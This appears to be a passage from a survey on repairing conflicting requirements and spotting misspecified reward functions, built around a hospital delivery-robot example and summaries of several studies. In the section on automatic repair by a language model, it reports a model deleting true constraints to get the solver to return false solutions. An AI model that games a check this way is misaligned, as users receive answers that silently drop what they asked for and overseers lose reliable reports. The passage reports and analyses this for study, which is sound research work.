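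A program can calculate how far a requirement has to weaken. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction*, give the example of a wind turbine that stands behind another one and receives less wind as a result. It should produce between 6 and 7 units of power but produces only 4.76, because the front turbine takes away 30% of the wind speed. The program first finds a minimal correction, which is to give up the assumption that the loss is 30%. It then removes that number from the equations and works out every value that would let the rear turbine meet its target. With a wind speed of 8 and an efficiency of 0.85, the condition is

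6 ≤ 8 × (1 − s) × 0.85 ≤ 7,

where s is the share of wind speed lost. Since s cannot be negative, this gives 0 ≤ s ≤ 2/17, or a loss of at most about 12%. The rear turbine's program sends this range to the front turbine's, which either finds a setting within it or refuses. In the hospital, the same calculation gives a meal round of at most 60 − 55 = 5 minutes, and the kitchen can then say whether such a short round is any use.

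Weakening can also limit a rule to the cases where it causes no trouble. In the mine-pump example, the pump should run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the two goals clash when both happen at once. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) describes a repair by Emmanuel Letier and colleagues, which weakens the first goal so that high water requires the pump to run only if the mine is free of methane. In temporal logic, the new goal is

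G((water & !methane) -> X(pump)).

The goal still applies in every situation except the one that caused the conflict. But the designer could have added the exception to the other goal instead, so that the pump stops when there is methane unless the water is high. This would also restore consistency, but it could cause an explosion in the mine. The designer can't choose between the two changes by logic alone, because the choice depends on whether a flood or an explosion is worse.

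Carvalho and colleagues automate the search for such changes. Their program looks for revised goals that resolve the conflict and stay close to the originals in wording and meaning. Preferring the closest revision is a sensible default when nobody has said what matters most. But the two repairs to the pump each add one exception to one goal, so closeness may not be enough to choose between them either.

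Adding a small amount of a resource may not help at all. If the hospital bought a battery that lasted nine minutes longer, the smallest loss would still be 6 unless the staff also shortened a job. Ten extra minutes would reduce the loss to 5, 15 would reduce it to 4, and 20 would reduce it to 2, since the robot would then have time for everything except the meals. Meeting all five requirements would take 40 extra minutes.

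### How the answer depends on the values

Changing the priorities can change which requirements the robot should drop.

| Values | Best correction | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | linen and meals (BC) | 6 |
| Linen worth 6 instead of 4 | medicines and meals (AC) | 7 |
| Meals worth 5 instead of 2 | medicines and samples (AD) | 8 |
| Medicines and linen worth 10 each | meals, samples and reserve (CDE) | 11 |

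In the last row, the best correction removes three requirements, although six others remove only two. Those six all give up the medicines or the linen, and the smallest loss among them is 12. The correction with the fewest removals is therefore not always the best. Choosing by the number of removals treats every requirement as equally important, and people rarely think they are.

A program can find the best correction without listing them all. Let y be 1 for a requirement that the robot drops and 0 for one that it keeps. The program then minimises

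5y_A + 4y_B + 2y_C + 3y_D + 6y_E

subject to

30(1 − y_A) + 25(1 − y_B) + 20(1 − y_C) + 10(1 − y_D) + 15(1 − y_E) ≤ 60.

The answer is y_B = y_C = 1, with a loss of 6. This is a weighted correction, because each requirement counts according to its value.

If the staff can rank the requirements but not give them numbers, the program can use the ranking. It goes down the list and keeps each requirement that fits with those already kept. The original values rank the reserve first, then medicines, linen, samples and meals. The program keeps the reserve and the medicines (45 minutes), skips the linen, keeps the samples (55 minutes) and skips the meals, so it again drops B and C.

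But a ranking and a set of weights can lead to different choices even when they put the requirements in the same order. Suppose the staff value medicines at 6, linen at 5, the reserve at 4, samples at 3 and meals at 2. If the program follows the ranking, it keeps medicines and linen but can't meet any of the other requirements, so it loses 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. If it uses the weights, it drops linen and meals and loses 7. Under a ranking, the program never drops a higher requirement to keep lower ones, however many there are. That suits a rule such as "never block a fire door", but it is too strict when the requirements are close in importance.

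### Questioning a repair

People may object to a repair once they see it. Russo and colleagues designed their weighted corrections for contradictory statistical tests so that users could challenge them. They prove that every dropped item belongs to a minimal conflict that contains no other dropped item, and this conflict is the reason for dropping it. ABE is such a conflict for the linen, since medicines, linen and the reserve together take 70 minutes, and ACE is one for the meals.

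A user who isn't satisfied can make the item mandatory, and the program then finds the best correction that keeps it. The user can also raise the item's value, which can only favour keeping it. Russo and colleagues calculate the increase needed by comparing the losses from the best correction that keeps the item and the best one that drops it. The best correction that keeps the linen loses 7 and the best one that drops it loses 6, so the margin is 1. If the staff raised the linen's value from 4 to 5, the two corrections would tie, and above 5 the robot would always carry the linen. For the meals, the margin is 2.

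A small margin means that a slight change in the values would reverse the decision, so the staff should think harder about them. Few people could say with confidence that clean linen is worth 4 and not 5. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* avoids such numbers for this reason, but a margin at least shows which of them matter. The staff don't need to settle whether the reserve is worth 6 or 8, for example, because the best correction is the same either way.

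### Offering several repairs

Decision analysts ran into this problem when they asked people to describe their preferences. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) deals with multicriteria decision aiding (MCDA), in which a program compares options on several criteria. A person adds statements one at a time, such as "this criterion matters at least as much as that one" or "this firm is high-risk", and the program looks for weights that satisfy them all. Eventually a new statement may contradict the earlier ones.

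Withdrawing the newest statement always restores consistency, because the earlier statements were consistent, and it's the easiest repair to think of. But the newest statement may be the one the person is surest about, just as a user whose instructions to a language model contradict each other over a long conversation may be surest about the latest one. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of older statements to withdraw instead, adds a condition that rules this set out, and searches again for the next smallest. In the hospital example, the condition y_B + y_C ≤ 1 would rule out dropping both linen and meals, and a search by value would next find AC.

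Mousseau and colleagues illustrate the method with data adapted from a bank, which sorts 39 firms into five categories by their risk of failure. The decision maker's answers are invented. After several consistent statements, the decision maker puts firm 31 in the second-riskiest category, and no set of weights fits any more. The program finds three statements, any one of which would resolve the conflict if the decision maker reconsidered it:

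- the third criterion matters at least as much as the fourth;
- firm 1 belongs in the safest category;
- firm 31 belongs in the second-riskiest category.

The decision maker weakens the last one to allow firm 31 in either the second or the third category. Later, the decision maker asks why the program won't put firm 39 in the middle category, and the statement about firm 1 is again part of the conflict. A requirement that keeps appearing in conflicts is worth rechecking, although it may just be hard to meet. For example, the hospital's medicines appear in four of the five conflicts because they take half the battery.

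The program keeps looking for repairs after it finds the smallest one, because people may prefer to withdraw two statements they consider unimportant rather than one they consider important. In the 2006 paper, people can also state how confident they are in each statement. In its example, the smallest repair has eight changes, but one of them overrides a judgement that the decision maker is "absolutely confident" about. When changes to confident judgements carry a larger penalty, a repair with nine changes has a total penalty one point lower than the smallest repair. Mousseau and colleagues expect people to be more likely to accept repairs chosen this way, but they did not test this.

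Confidence in a requirement's wording differs from the requirement's importance. The hospital staff care most about the emergency reserve, but they might be unsure of its wording. A requirement with high value and low confidence is a good candidate for rewording.

### How people revise inconsistent beliefs

All these methods assume that people want to give up as little as possible. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption in three online experiments. Participants read short everyday scenarios. In one, they read that if people are worried, they find it difficult to concentrate, that Alice was worried, and that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. They were told that the last statement was true, so one of the others had to change.

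In the first experiment, participants explained the contradiction in their own words. In the second, they received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy (for example, that people with good coping strategies may still be able to concentrate) and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The third experiment replaced each general rule with several specific ones.

| Experiment | People | Responses counted as "non-minimal" | Share of classified responses |
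|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explanations that imply changing a rule and not a fact | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Changes to a rule, or to more than two statements | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | More changes than consistency required | 67% |

In the first two experiments, a change counts as "minimal" if it gives up a specific fact rather than a general rule. Vasileiou and colleagues reason that a rule contains more information, so giving up the fact preserves more. They acknowledge that this definition isn't part of classical theories of belief revision. In those theories, giving up the rule about worry and giving up the fact that Alice was worried are equally valid. Each is also a minimal correction set as defined for the hospital robot, because each restores consistency by removing one statement. The 83% and 86% therefore show that people prefer to change rules, but not that they change more statements than they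 need to.

The third experiment did measure how many changes participants made. In the two simpler types of scenario, one change was enough, but participants made an average of 2.14 and 2.87. In the most complex type, two changes were enough, but participants made an average of 3.81.

One reading is that people over-correct, in which case a tool should point out anything they could restore. The other is that people repair the cause of the problem, including in places where it hasn't yet shown up. One scenario has four rules, under which sugary orange juice and sugary cola each give energy to Tom and to Sarah. Then the orange juice fails to give Tom energy, and the explanation is that a sugary drink may not help someone with a metabolic disorder. Changing the rule about Tom and orange juice is enough to make the rules consistent with what happened. But if Tom has a metabolic disorder, the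 rule about Tom and cola is doubtful too, so someone who follows the explanation will change both.

The averages fit this second reading quite well. Following the explanation this way takes two changes in Tom's scenario, and the average for scenarios of that type was 2.14. In one of the most complex scenarios, Patrick's hands don't shake during a speech and he has no butterflies in his stomach, because he has practised managing stress. Changing both rules about speeches restores consistency, and also changing the two matching rules about interviews brings the total to four changes, close to the average of 3.81. Averages can't prove that people changed these particular rules, and some may have made unrelated changes. The instructions also required people to accept the explanation as trustworthy, which encouraged them to apply it.

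For objectives, the two readings suggest different tools. Dropping the linen resolves tonight's conflict, but the same conflict will return tomorrow. Staff who change the standing rule from "linen on every round" to "linen on every second round" make a larger change for a good reason, but a tool that always offers the smallest repair for tonight wouldn't suggest it.

The experiments involved beliefs about drinks, matches and noisy neighbours, and participants lost nothing by abandoning a belief. If hospital staff drop the linen requirement, patients go without clean sheets, so staff may be more reluctant to make extra changes, though the experiments didn't test this.

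### Automatic repair by a language model

A language model can also do the repair. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, had models translate 77 puzzles about scheduling, seating, map colouring and similar tasks into formal constraints for a solver. If the solver found no solution, a program used deletion filtering to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The model then received these constraints, with instructions to correct or remove any that misrepresented the problem. If all of them were faithful, it was to leave them unchanged, and the system would report that the problem had no solution. The model had up to three attempts.

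In one case, the task was to schedule six workers over five days. Seven requirements conflicted: a rule about staffing the last day and a limit on how much each of the six workers could work. The model had written the staffing rule more strictly than the puzzle required. It identified this error and relaxed the rule, and the solver then found a valid schedule.

For comparison, Sarkar ran the same procedure with only the solver's message that no solution existed. On the stronger of the two models, gemma4:31b, the system handled 84.4% of the puzzles correctly without repair, 88.3% with the plain message and 89.6% with the minimal conflict. The last two figures differ by one puzzle. The same model solved 98.7% when it reasoned in words without a solver, so repair wasn't the most accurate method here.

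The effect was much larger for the weaker model, deepseek-v3.2, on the 14 puzzles that had no solution. The system returned false solutions to 11 of them (79%) after the plain message and to one (7%) after the minimal conflict. In one puzzle, four regions all bordered each other and only three colours were available. After the plain message, the model weakened the rule that neighbours must differ, and the system returned a map with two neighbours in the same colour. When the model received that rule as the conflict, it kept the rule, and the system correctly reported that the puzzle was impossible.

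When asked to solve these 14 puzzles directly, without a solver, the weaker model invented no solutions. Repeatedly being told that no solution existed seems to have led it to remove true constraints until it got one. This is a serious risk for any automatic repair, because rewarding the model for reaching consistency also rewards it for deleting what the user asked for.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the minimal conflict, because the prompt that included it also told the model that it could leave the constraints unchanged if the problem was impossible, and the plain message did not. That permission alone might have prevented many of the false solutions. Adding the same sentence to the plain message could separate the two effects. The large difference was also measured on only 14 puzzles and one model.

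### Why consistency doesn't restore the intention

A repair starts from a conflict, so it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Sarkar notes that if a model leaves out a constraint and the puzzle remains solvable, the solver returns an answer and the repair never begins. The benchmark could catch such errors because it had a separate program that contained the correct constraints, but the hospital has no such program for what its staff really want.

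Even the best possible correction can keep the wrong items. In an example from Russo and colleagues with 14 statistical test results, the weighted correction drops three false results but keeps two other false ones because they are consistent with the rest. If a user then insists on restoring one of the dropped results, raising its weight from 1,000 to 1,031 is enough to make the program find a new consistent set that includes it, even though it is false.

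For the hospital robot, the weights even favor keeping the badly worded requirement. The emergency reserve has the highest value, so the three corrections that remove it have among the highest losses, at 10 or 11. The staff gave it that value because they care about emergencies, but the program applies the value to the requirement as written, which the robot can satisfy by waiting in the basement.

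Dropping a requirement can also remove a safeguard that nobody had noticed. Suppose the meals were always the robot's last delivery, so it ended every round on a ward. Once the staff drop the meal requirement, none of the remaining requirements keeps the robot upstairs. The staff therefore need to check the repaired set for unwanted plans, even if they already checked every requirement in it before the repair.

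## Showing people what a reward function would make the system do

Suppose the hospital staff never wrote down the emergency reserve. The robot then has four requirements (medicines, linen, meals and samples), which take 85 minutes in total. They have two minimal conflict sets, ABC and ABD. The best correction is to drop the linen, for a loss of 4. The robot then delivers the medicines and meals and collects the samples, which takes exactly 60 minutes, so it ends every round with a flat battery.

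If a nurse asks why the linen is missing, the program answers that linen conflicts with medicines and meals together, and with medicines and samples together. Both statements are true, but neither mentions emergencies. The staff could reread the three remaining requirements and find nothing wrong with them.

The reward function also gives no sign that an aim worth 6 is missing, since the chosen round scores 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, the highest total available. A system could ask people what they left out, but people can also find an omission themselves if they see what the reward function contains or what it would make the robot do.

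### Ways to show a reward function

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides methods for explaining reward functions into two groups. Some show the reward function's features (the properties of a situation that it counts) and the weight of each. Others show behaviour, which requires a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system learns its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards.

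| Method | What the hospital staff would see | Needs a policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Medicines 5, linen 4, samples 3, meals 2 | No |
| Subset | The largest weights only: medicines 5, linen 4 | No |
| Abstraction | Combined features: clinical jobs 8, housekeeping 6 | No |
| Demonstration | The best round, or the worst | Yes |
| Policy summary | What the robot does in a few important situations | Yes |
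| Decomposed values | How much each feature contributes to the expected total for an action | Yes |

The staff can use the first three methods once someone has written the reward function. They can use the other three only once the robot has a policy, although a planner can find the best behaviour for a problem this small without training.

The full list leaves nothing out, but Sanneman and Shah note that people may not be able to keep many features in mind at once or work out a plan from the weights. If the reward function is a neural network, its features may mean nothing to a person. A subset is easier to read, but the staff can't use it to discover the missing reserve, because they can't tell whether the reserve is missing from the reward function or only from the display. The abstraction could be worse, since a nurse might assume that "clinical jobs" includes emergencies.

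A demonstration would show the robot stopping with an empty battery, if the staff watch to the end and the display includes the charge. A policy summary might leave this out. One common method, which Sanneman and Shah planned to use, picks the situations where the best and worst actions differ most in expected reward, as calculated from the reward function under examination. If that function gives no value to answering emergency calls, a call at minute 59 won't count as an important situation.

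Sanneman and Shah proposed an experiment to find out which methods people understand best. It has four settings, ranging from a simple grid to a navigation task that people perform while monitoring a second robot. They expected explanations based on features and weights to work better in simple settings, and explanations based on behaviour to work better in complex ones. They also expected monitoring to reduce understanding without changing which kind of explanation worked better. The 2021 paper reports no results.

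Its proposed measures are useful in themselves. People would describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick its features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, choose the best of several behaviours, and demonstrate the behaviour they think is best. The score for a demonstration is

1 − (R* − R_H) / R*,

where R* is the highest possible reward and R_H is the reward for the person's demonstration. A nurse who assumes that the robot keeps a reserve would demonstrate a round with only the medicines and samples. The reward function gives this round 8 points out of a possible 10, so she scores 0.8, a small penalty for misunderstanding what happens in an emergency.

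The list of features could reveal more. If it includes "keep a reserve" and the nurse ticks it, she loses marks because the robot's reward function has no such feature, but the hospital can see from her mistake what the function is missing. This works only if whoever prepared the list thought to include the reserve.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

People mostly design reward functions by training a system, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward function this way. Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people doing this for an hour each. All came from US research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

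The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

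A correct reward function is easy to write. It gives 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, such as a reward for drinking.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward function and compared it with the intended behaviour. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) produced the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) did. The other 16 (53%) failed to specify the task, although each had only four numbers to set. Someone who tested a faulty reward function only on easy layouts could have missed the problem.

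One participant chose these rewards:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The agent maximises its total reward by staying at the water and drinking forever, even though this reward function looks reasonable as a ranking of how good each state is. Staying there earns it 0.3 points on most steps. In the smaller of the two grids, the food can be nine steps away. An agent that reaches it can eat for about ten steps, on average, before it becomes thirsty and has to walk back, losing 1 point per step. The walk cancels nearly everything the agent earned by eating.

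Most participants (83%) made comments showing that they were rating how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that how often the agent visits a state matters. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty reward functions. Showing these participants a list of weights probably wouldn't have helped, since they had chosen the weights themselves and misjudged the result.

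They also found overfitting, in which a reward function works well only with a particular algorithm or its settings. Twenty-two people tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had abandoned an earlier function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's early attempt gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training games, while the final choice gave 1,031. Comparing reward functions across algorithms is a demanding test, because participants only had to find one combination of reward and algorithm that worked.

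A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then lowered the discount factor, a setting that controls how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Poor behaviour after training may therefore come from the algorithm's settings rather than the reward function. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that the reward function is right, because a different algorithm might find a loophole that this one missed.

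### Checking the reasons behind a reward

Some checks of a reward function don't require training a policy. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes one for reward functions learned from people's rankings of past behaviour. Several reward functions often fit the same rankings.

In one example, a self-driving car learns from data in which drivers always stop for pedestrians walking dogs, but no dog appears alone. The data fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, only for pedestrians with dogs, for either pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended reward is for stopping for either pedestrians or dogs. If the program learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, the car may not stop for a dog that has run into the road by itself.

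In the check, the program explains its reward in a situation from the data, such as a pedestrian with two dogs, by reporting the reward and how much each feature contributed. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a later paper by the same team, gives sample numbers of 0.25 for a pedestrian, 0.15 for dogs, 0.5 for a pedestrian and dogs together, and 0.1 for other objects. A tester can see from these that dogs count for little unless they are with a pedestrian. The tester can find this fault without thinking of a dog alone in the road or collecting data on it.

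The full procedure has four steps:

1. The program finds the reward function that is most probable given the ranked behaviours.
2. It explains this function's reward in each test situation.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or compares the explanation with one from another reward function that fits the data, and picks the better of the two.
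4. The program rules out the reward functions that don't match this feedback, chooses the most probable of those left, and returns to step 2 until every explanation passes.

To decide what matches, the program treats an explanation as a list of numbers, X_R(s), with one contribution for each feature in situation s under reward function R. If the tester prefers the explanation from R₁ to the one from R₂, the program keeps only the reward functions whose own explanation is closer to the first:

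distance(X_R₁(s), X_R(s)) < distance(X_R₂(s), X_R(s)).

It then updates the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule,

P(R | data, feedback) ∝ P(feedback | R) × P(data | R) × P(R),

where the first factor on the right is zero for any function that breaks one of these conditions and equal for all the others. For neural networks, the program uses a penalty that grows with the mismatch instead of ruling functions out completely.

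Suppose the hospital robot has to learn its reward function from the staff's rankings of old rounds. In those records, every round that ended with a low battery also ended late, and the staff ranked such rounds badly. The program can't tell which of the two they disliked. Three reward functions fit:

| Reward function | Late | Low battery |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | −1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 0 | −1 |
| R₃ | −0.5 | −0.5 |

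The program uses R₁, which puts the whole penalty on lateness, to explain a late round with a low battery. A nurse rejects this explanation and prefers the one from R₃. The program drops R₁ but keeps R₂, whose explanation is closer to that of R₃ (a distance of 0.71) than to that of R₁ (1.41). One more comparison would be enough to choose between R₂ and R₃.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that when a reward function is a weighted sum of features, one correct explanation from the tester is enough to recover the whole function. The result is modest, because the contributions in this case are the weights themselves, and a tester who could supply them could have written the reward function directly.

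Comparing two explanations is easier. If the explanations are random, each comparison halves the set of possible functions on average, so removing x% of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, or about seven for 99%. Real explanations are not random, and in the experiments accuracy kept improving until 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds where the training data were misleading. In one, the data contained no lava, so the program could not learn from them that lava was dangerous. The average reward was −7.72 without explanations and −2.50, the best possible, with rankings of explanations. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, because accuracy without explanations levelled off at 128 ranked behaviours for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

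The type of explanation mattered. A saliency map shows how strongly each feature affects the reward, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it. In the world with pedestrians and dogs, feedback on saliency maps gave an average reward of −15.6, much worse than the −4.19 without explanations. Explanations that also showed the direction of each effect gave −2.01, almost the best possible.

These experiments had no human testers, and the mathematical results assume that every ranking of explanations is correct. People may find the numbers hard to judge, particularly when a reward function has dozens of features. The method also needs the right features from the start. If battery charge isn't one of them, the program can't propose a reward function that includes it, and the nurse could reject every explanation without ever seeing a correct one.

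### Comparing rankings of behaviour

A person who can't judge weights or contributions may still be able to say which of two rounds went better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person. A trajectory is one complete behaviour, such as a round. The person ranks several trajectories, and the program ranks the same ones by their total reward. The coefficient is

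(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The staff might rank four rounds for the hospital robot without its reserve requirement. Their ranking follows the original values, in which keeping at least 15 minutes of charge is worth 6.

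| Round | Charge left | Reward function's total | Value to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, samples | 20 minutes | 8 | 14 |
| Meals, samples | 30 minutes | 5 | 11 |
| Medicines, meals, samples | 0 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Medicines, linen | 5 minutes | 9 | 9 |

Four rounds make six pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of the first and second rounds, and of the third and fourth. They disagree on the other four pairs, each of which compares a round that keeps a reserve with one that doesn't. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33. The staff only have to prefer the rounds that leave the robot able to answer a call. They don't have to state the missing requirement or assign it a value.

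The choice of rounds is crucial, though. If the staff rank three rounds that all leave at least 20 minutes of charge, such as medicines with samples, linen with samples, and meals with samples, the two rankings agree completely. The coefficient is then 1 even though the reserve is missing from the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using different kinds of trajectories. They produced theirs with agents partly trained on different reward functions, so this approach may need some training at the start. Once a person has ranked the trajectories, a program can score any number of reward functions without further training.

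A reward function can also have a high coefficient despite a serious error. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward function gives a car 10 points for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. An option with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient would be the same if the only disagreement were trivial.

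### Does the coefficient help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient, again on the Hungry Thirsty task, with 11 people who used reinforcement learning in their studies, research or work. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions at a time. Each person did this in three ways: with only the reward functions, with the coefficient for each function as well, and with both the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings.

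| Information | Chose the better reward function |
|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% |
| With the coefficient | 93% |
| With the coefficient and chart | 95% |

According to the paper's abstract, the coefficient increased success by 41%. This is a relative increase; the absolute increase was 28 to 30 percentage points. The rounded percentages in the table give a relative increase of 43% or 46%, and rounding could explain the difference from 41%. When participants saw only the reward functions, more than half did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

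But the "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, which counts the steps without hunger. Participants could therefore see from the coefficient which reward function agreed better with the true score, and the experiment mainly shows that they used this information. A real expert might rank some trajectories wrongly, and the comparison left out the time needed to make the ranking. Two participants least liked the version with the coefficient but no chart, because a single number didn't show where the rankings differed.

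In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the weights themselves instead of choosing between finished reward functions. They set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. All 11 practitioners could see whether their reward function gave the preferred clip in each pair a higher total, and six also saw the coefficient.

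Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the target 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. Both groups were very small, and the one without the coefficient had only five people. Its reported average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 imply, allowing for rounding, that one person's reward function succeeded every time and the other four never did, so one more person with a reward function that always succeeded would have doubled the group's average.

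Participants adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, with or without the coefficient. The researchers therefore also had a program find weights that maximised a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on these weights landed on the target 70% of the time. Automating the search saves work, but the comparisons used to set the weights can no longer serve as an independent test of them. For that, the staff would need to rank new rounds, preferably in situations the first set didn't cover.

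### Judging whether an update helped

After someone changes a reward function or corrects the system's behaviour, they need to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to show people the difference. Its 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board. They knew how many points each ball added and how many the lava subtracted. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the program switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections.

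One group learned only that the agent had changed. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One of these groups saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

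People who saw the contrasting board were best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. The benefit was greatest when the update was harmful. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The second group accepted most of the harmful updates, which resembles affirmation bias.

Seeing the same board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, they recognised this 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board. They also agreed more strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (a rating of 5.06 against 4.55). Similarly, hospital staff who tested their robot only on the round that had gone wrong would see that the problem was gone, but might not notice a new one on another ward.

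The size of the effect is convincing, but the p-values may be too small. The accuracy tests appear to treat every choice as independent, although each participant made up to five and one person's choices are likely to be similar. The contrasting board could also mislead people, because a policy that does badly on one board may be better on most of the others.

The bigger difficulty in finding faulty objectives is that the program used the true score to pick the contrasting board. If the hospital had a correct score for the robot's rounds, it could train the robot on that score and wouldn't need to check the reward function. Without one, a program could pick situations where the two policies behave most differently and let the staff decide which behaviour is better.

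One such moment comes after the medicines and samples, with 20 minutes of charge left. The robot with the reserve waits for a call, while the one without it sets off with the meals. If the simulation then includes an emergency, the staff will see the robot without the reserve fail to answer it. If the simulation has no emergencies, they will see one robot delivering meals and the other standing still, and they may well prefer the one delivering meals.

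## Having the system ask about what was left unsaid

A system can look for gaps in its objectives and ask about them, so people don't have to notice every omission. To choose useful questions, it needs some idea of why people leave things out.

People write objectives for the system they imagine, which may not be the one they have. Someone who asks for tea doesn't add that it should contain water, because they can't picture tea without it. A nurse who believes the hospital robot always parks on a ward has no reason to write "don't finish in the basement". In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking people whether they have stated everything they need is therefore no use. The nurse would honestly say yes. But she could easily answer "Would you mind if I finished in the basement?", so the system has to work out which specific questions to ask.

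### Starting from the plan a person has in mind

In *Goal Alignment*, the user gives the robot a plan as well as a goal. The user who wants tea tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in a model of what the user believes and see how the plan would end. Let S be that final state, G^H the stated goal and G* everything the user wants. If the plan would have satisfied the user, then

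G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S.

Here S includes the facts that the tea is ready, that it contains good leaves and that the robot has used a ladder. If another plan achieves everything in S, the robot doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether it has to use the ladder. It stops when it has a plan that covers everything the user might still want, or when the user insists on something it can't achieve.

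To decide what to ask first, the program estimates how likely the user is to want each fact f:

P(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan for G^H and f|).

The program calculates both costs in the user's model, and β represents the program's assumption about how efficiently people plan. Fetching a ladder would be wasted effort if any leaves were acceptable, so the program assigns the good leaves a high probability.

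A sample round from the staff could expose the hospital's badly worded reserve requirement in the same way. If their round ends with the robot on the second floor, S includes that fact. The robot would then either finish its own round there or ask whether it had to.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one item from each goal and changing the user's model at random. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything in S and asked no questions. The method avoided few questions in the block-stacking problems, where S was small. In one of these, the robot asked an average of 6.4 out of 7 possible questions. A program supplied the answers, so the tests don't show whether people would answer correctly.

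### From a stated reward to a set of expectations

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from a reward function instead of a plan. It defines an expectation as a constraint on how often the robot visits certain states, such as "never enter the isolation room" or "reach the ward at some point". The user chooses a reward function that, in the user's model of the robot, would lead to behaviour that meets every expectation. The reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's own model breaks an expectation.

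Under this definition, a user who reasons perfectly can still write a misspecified reward function if their model is wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward function works in both models. In their example, one switch takes a robot to a safe state and another takes it to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused the two. Any reward function that makes the robot press the correct switch will look wrong to the supervisor. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function to recover. But the example only works because the robot receives its reward for pressing a switch and can't act afterwards. If the supervisor could reward the outcome, "end in the safe state" would work in both models.

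The stated reward function still narrows down what the user expected. If the user thought that every optimal policy would be acceptable, two things follow in the user's model:

- If some optimal policy visits a state, the user did not want to forbid that state.
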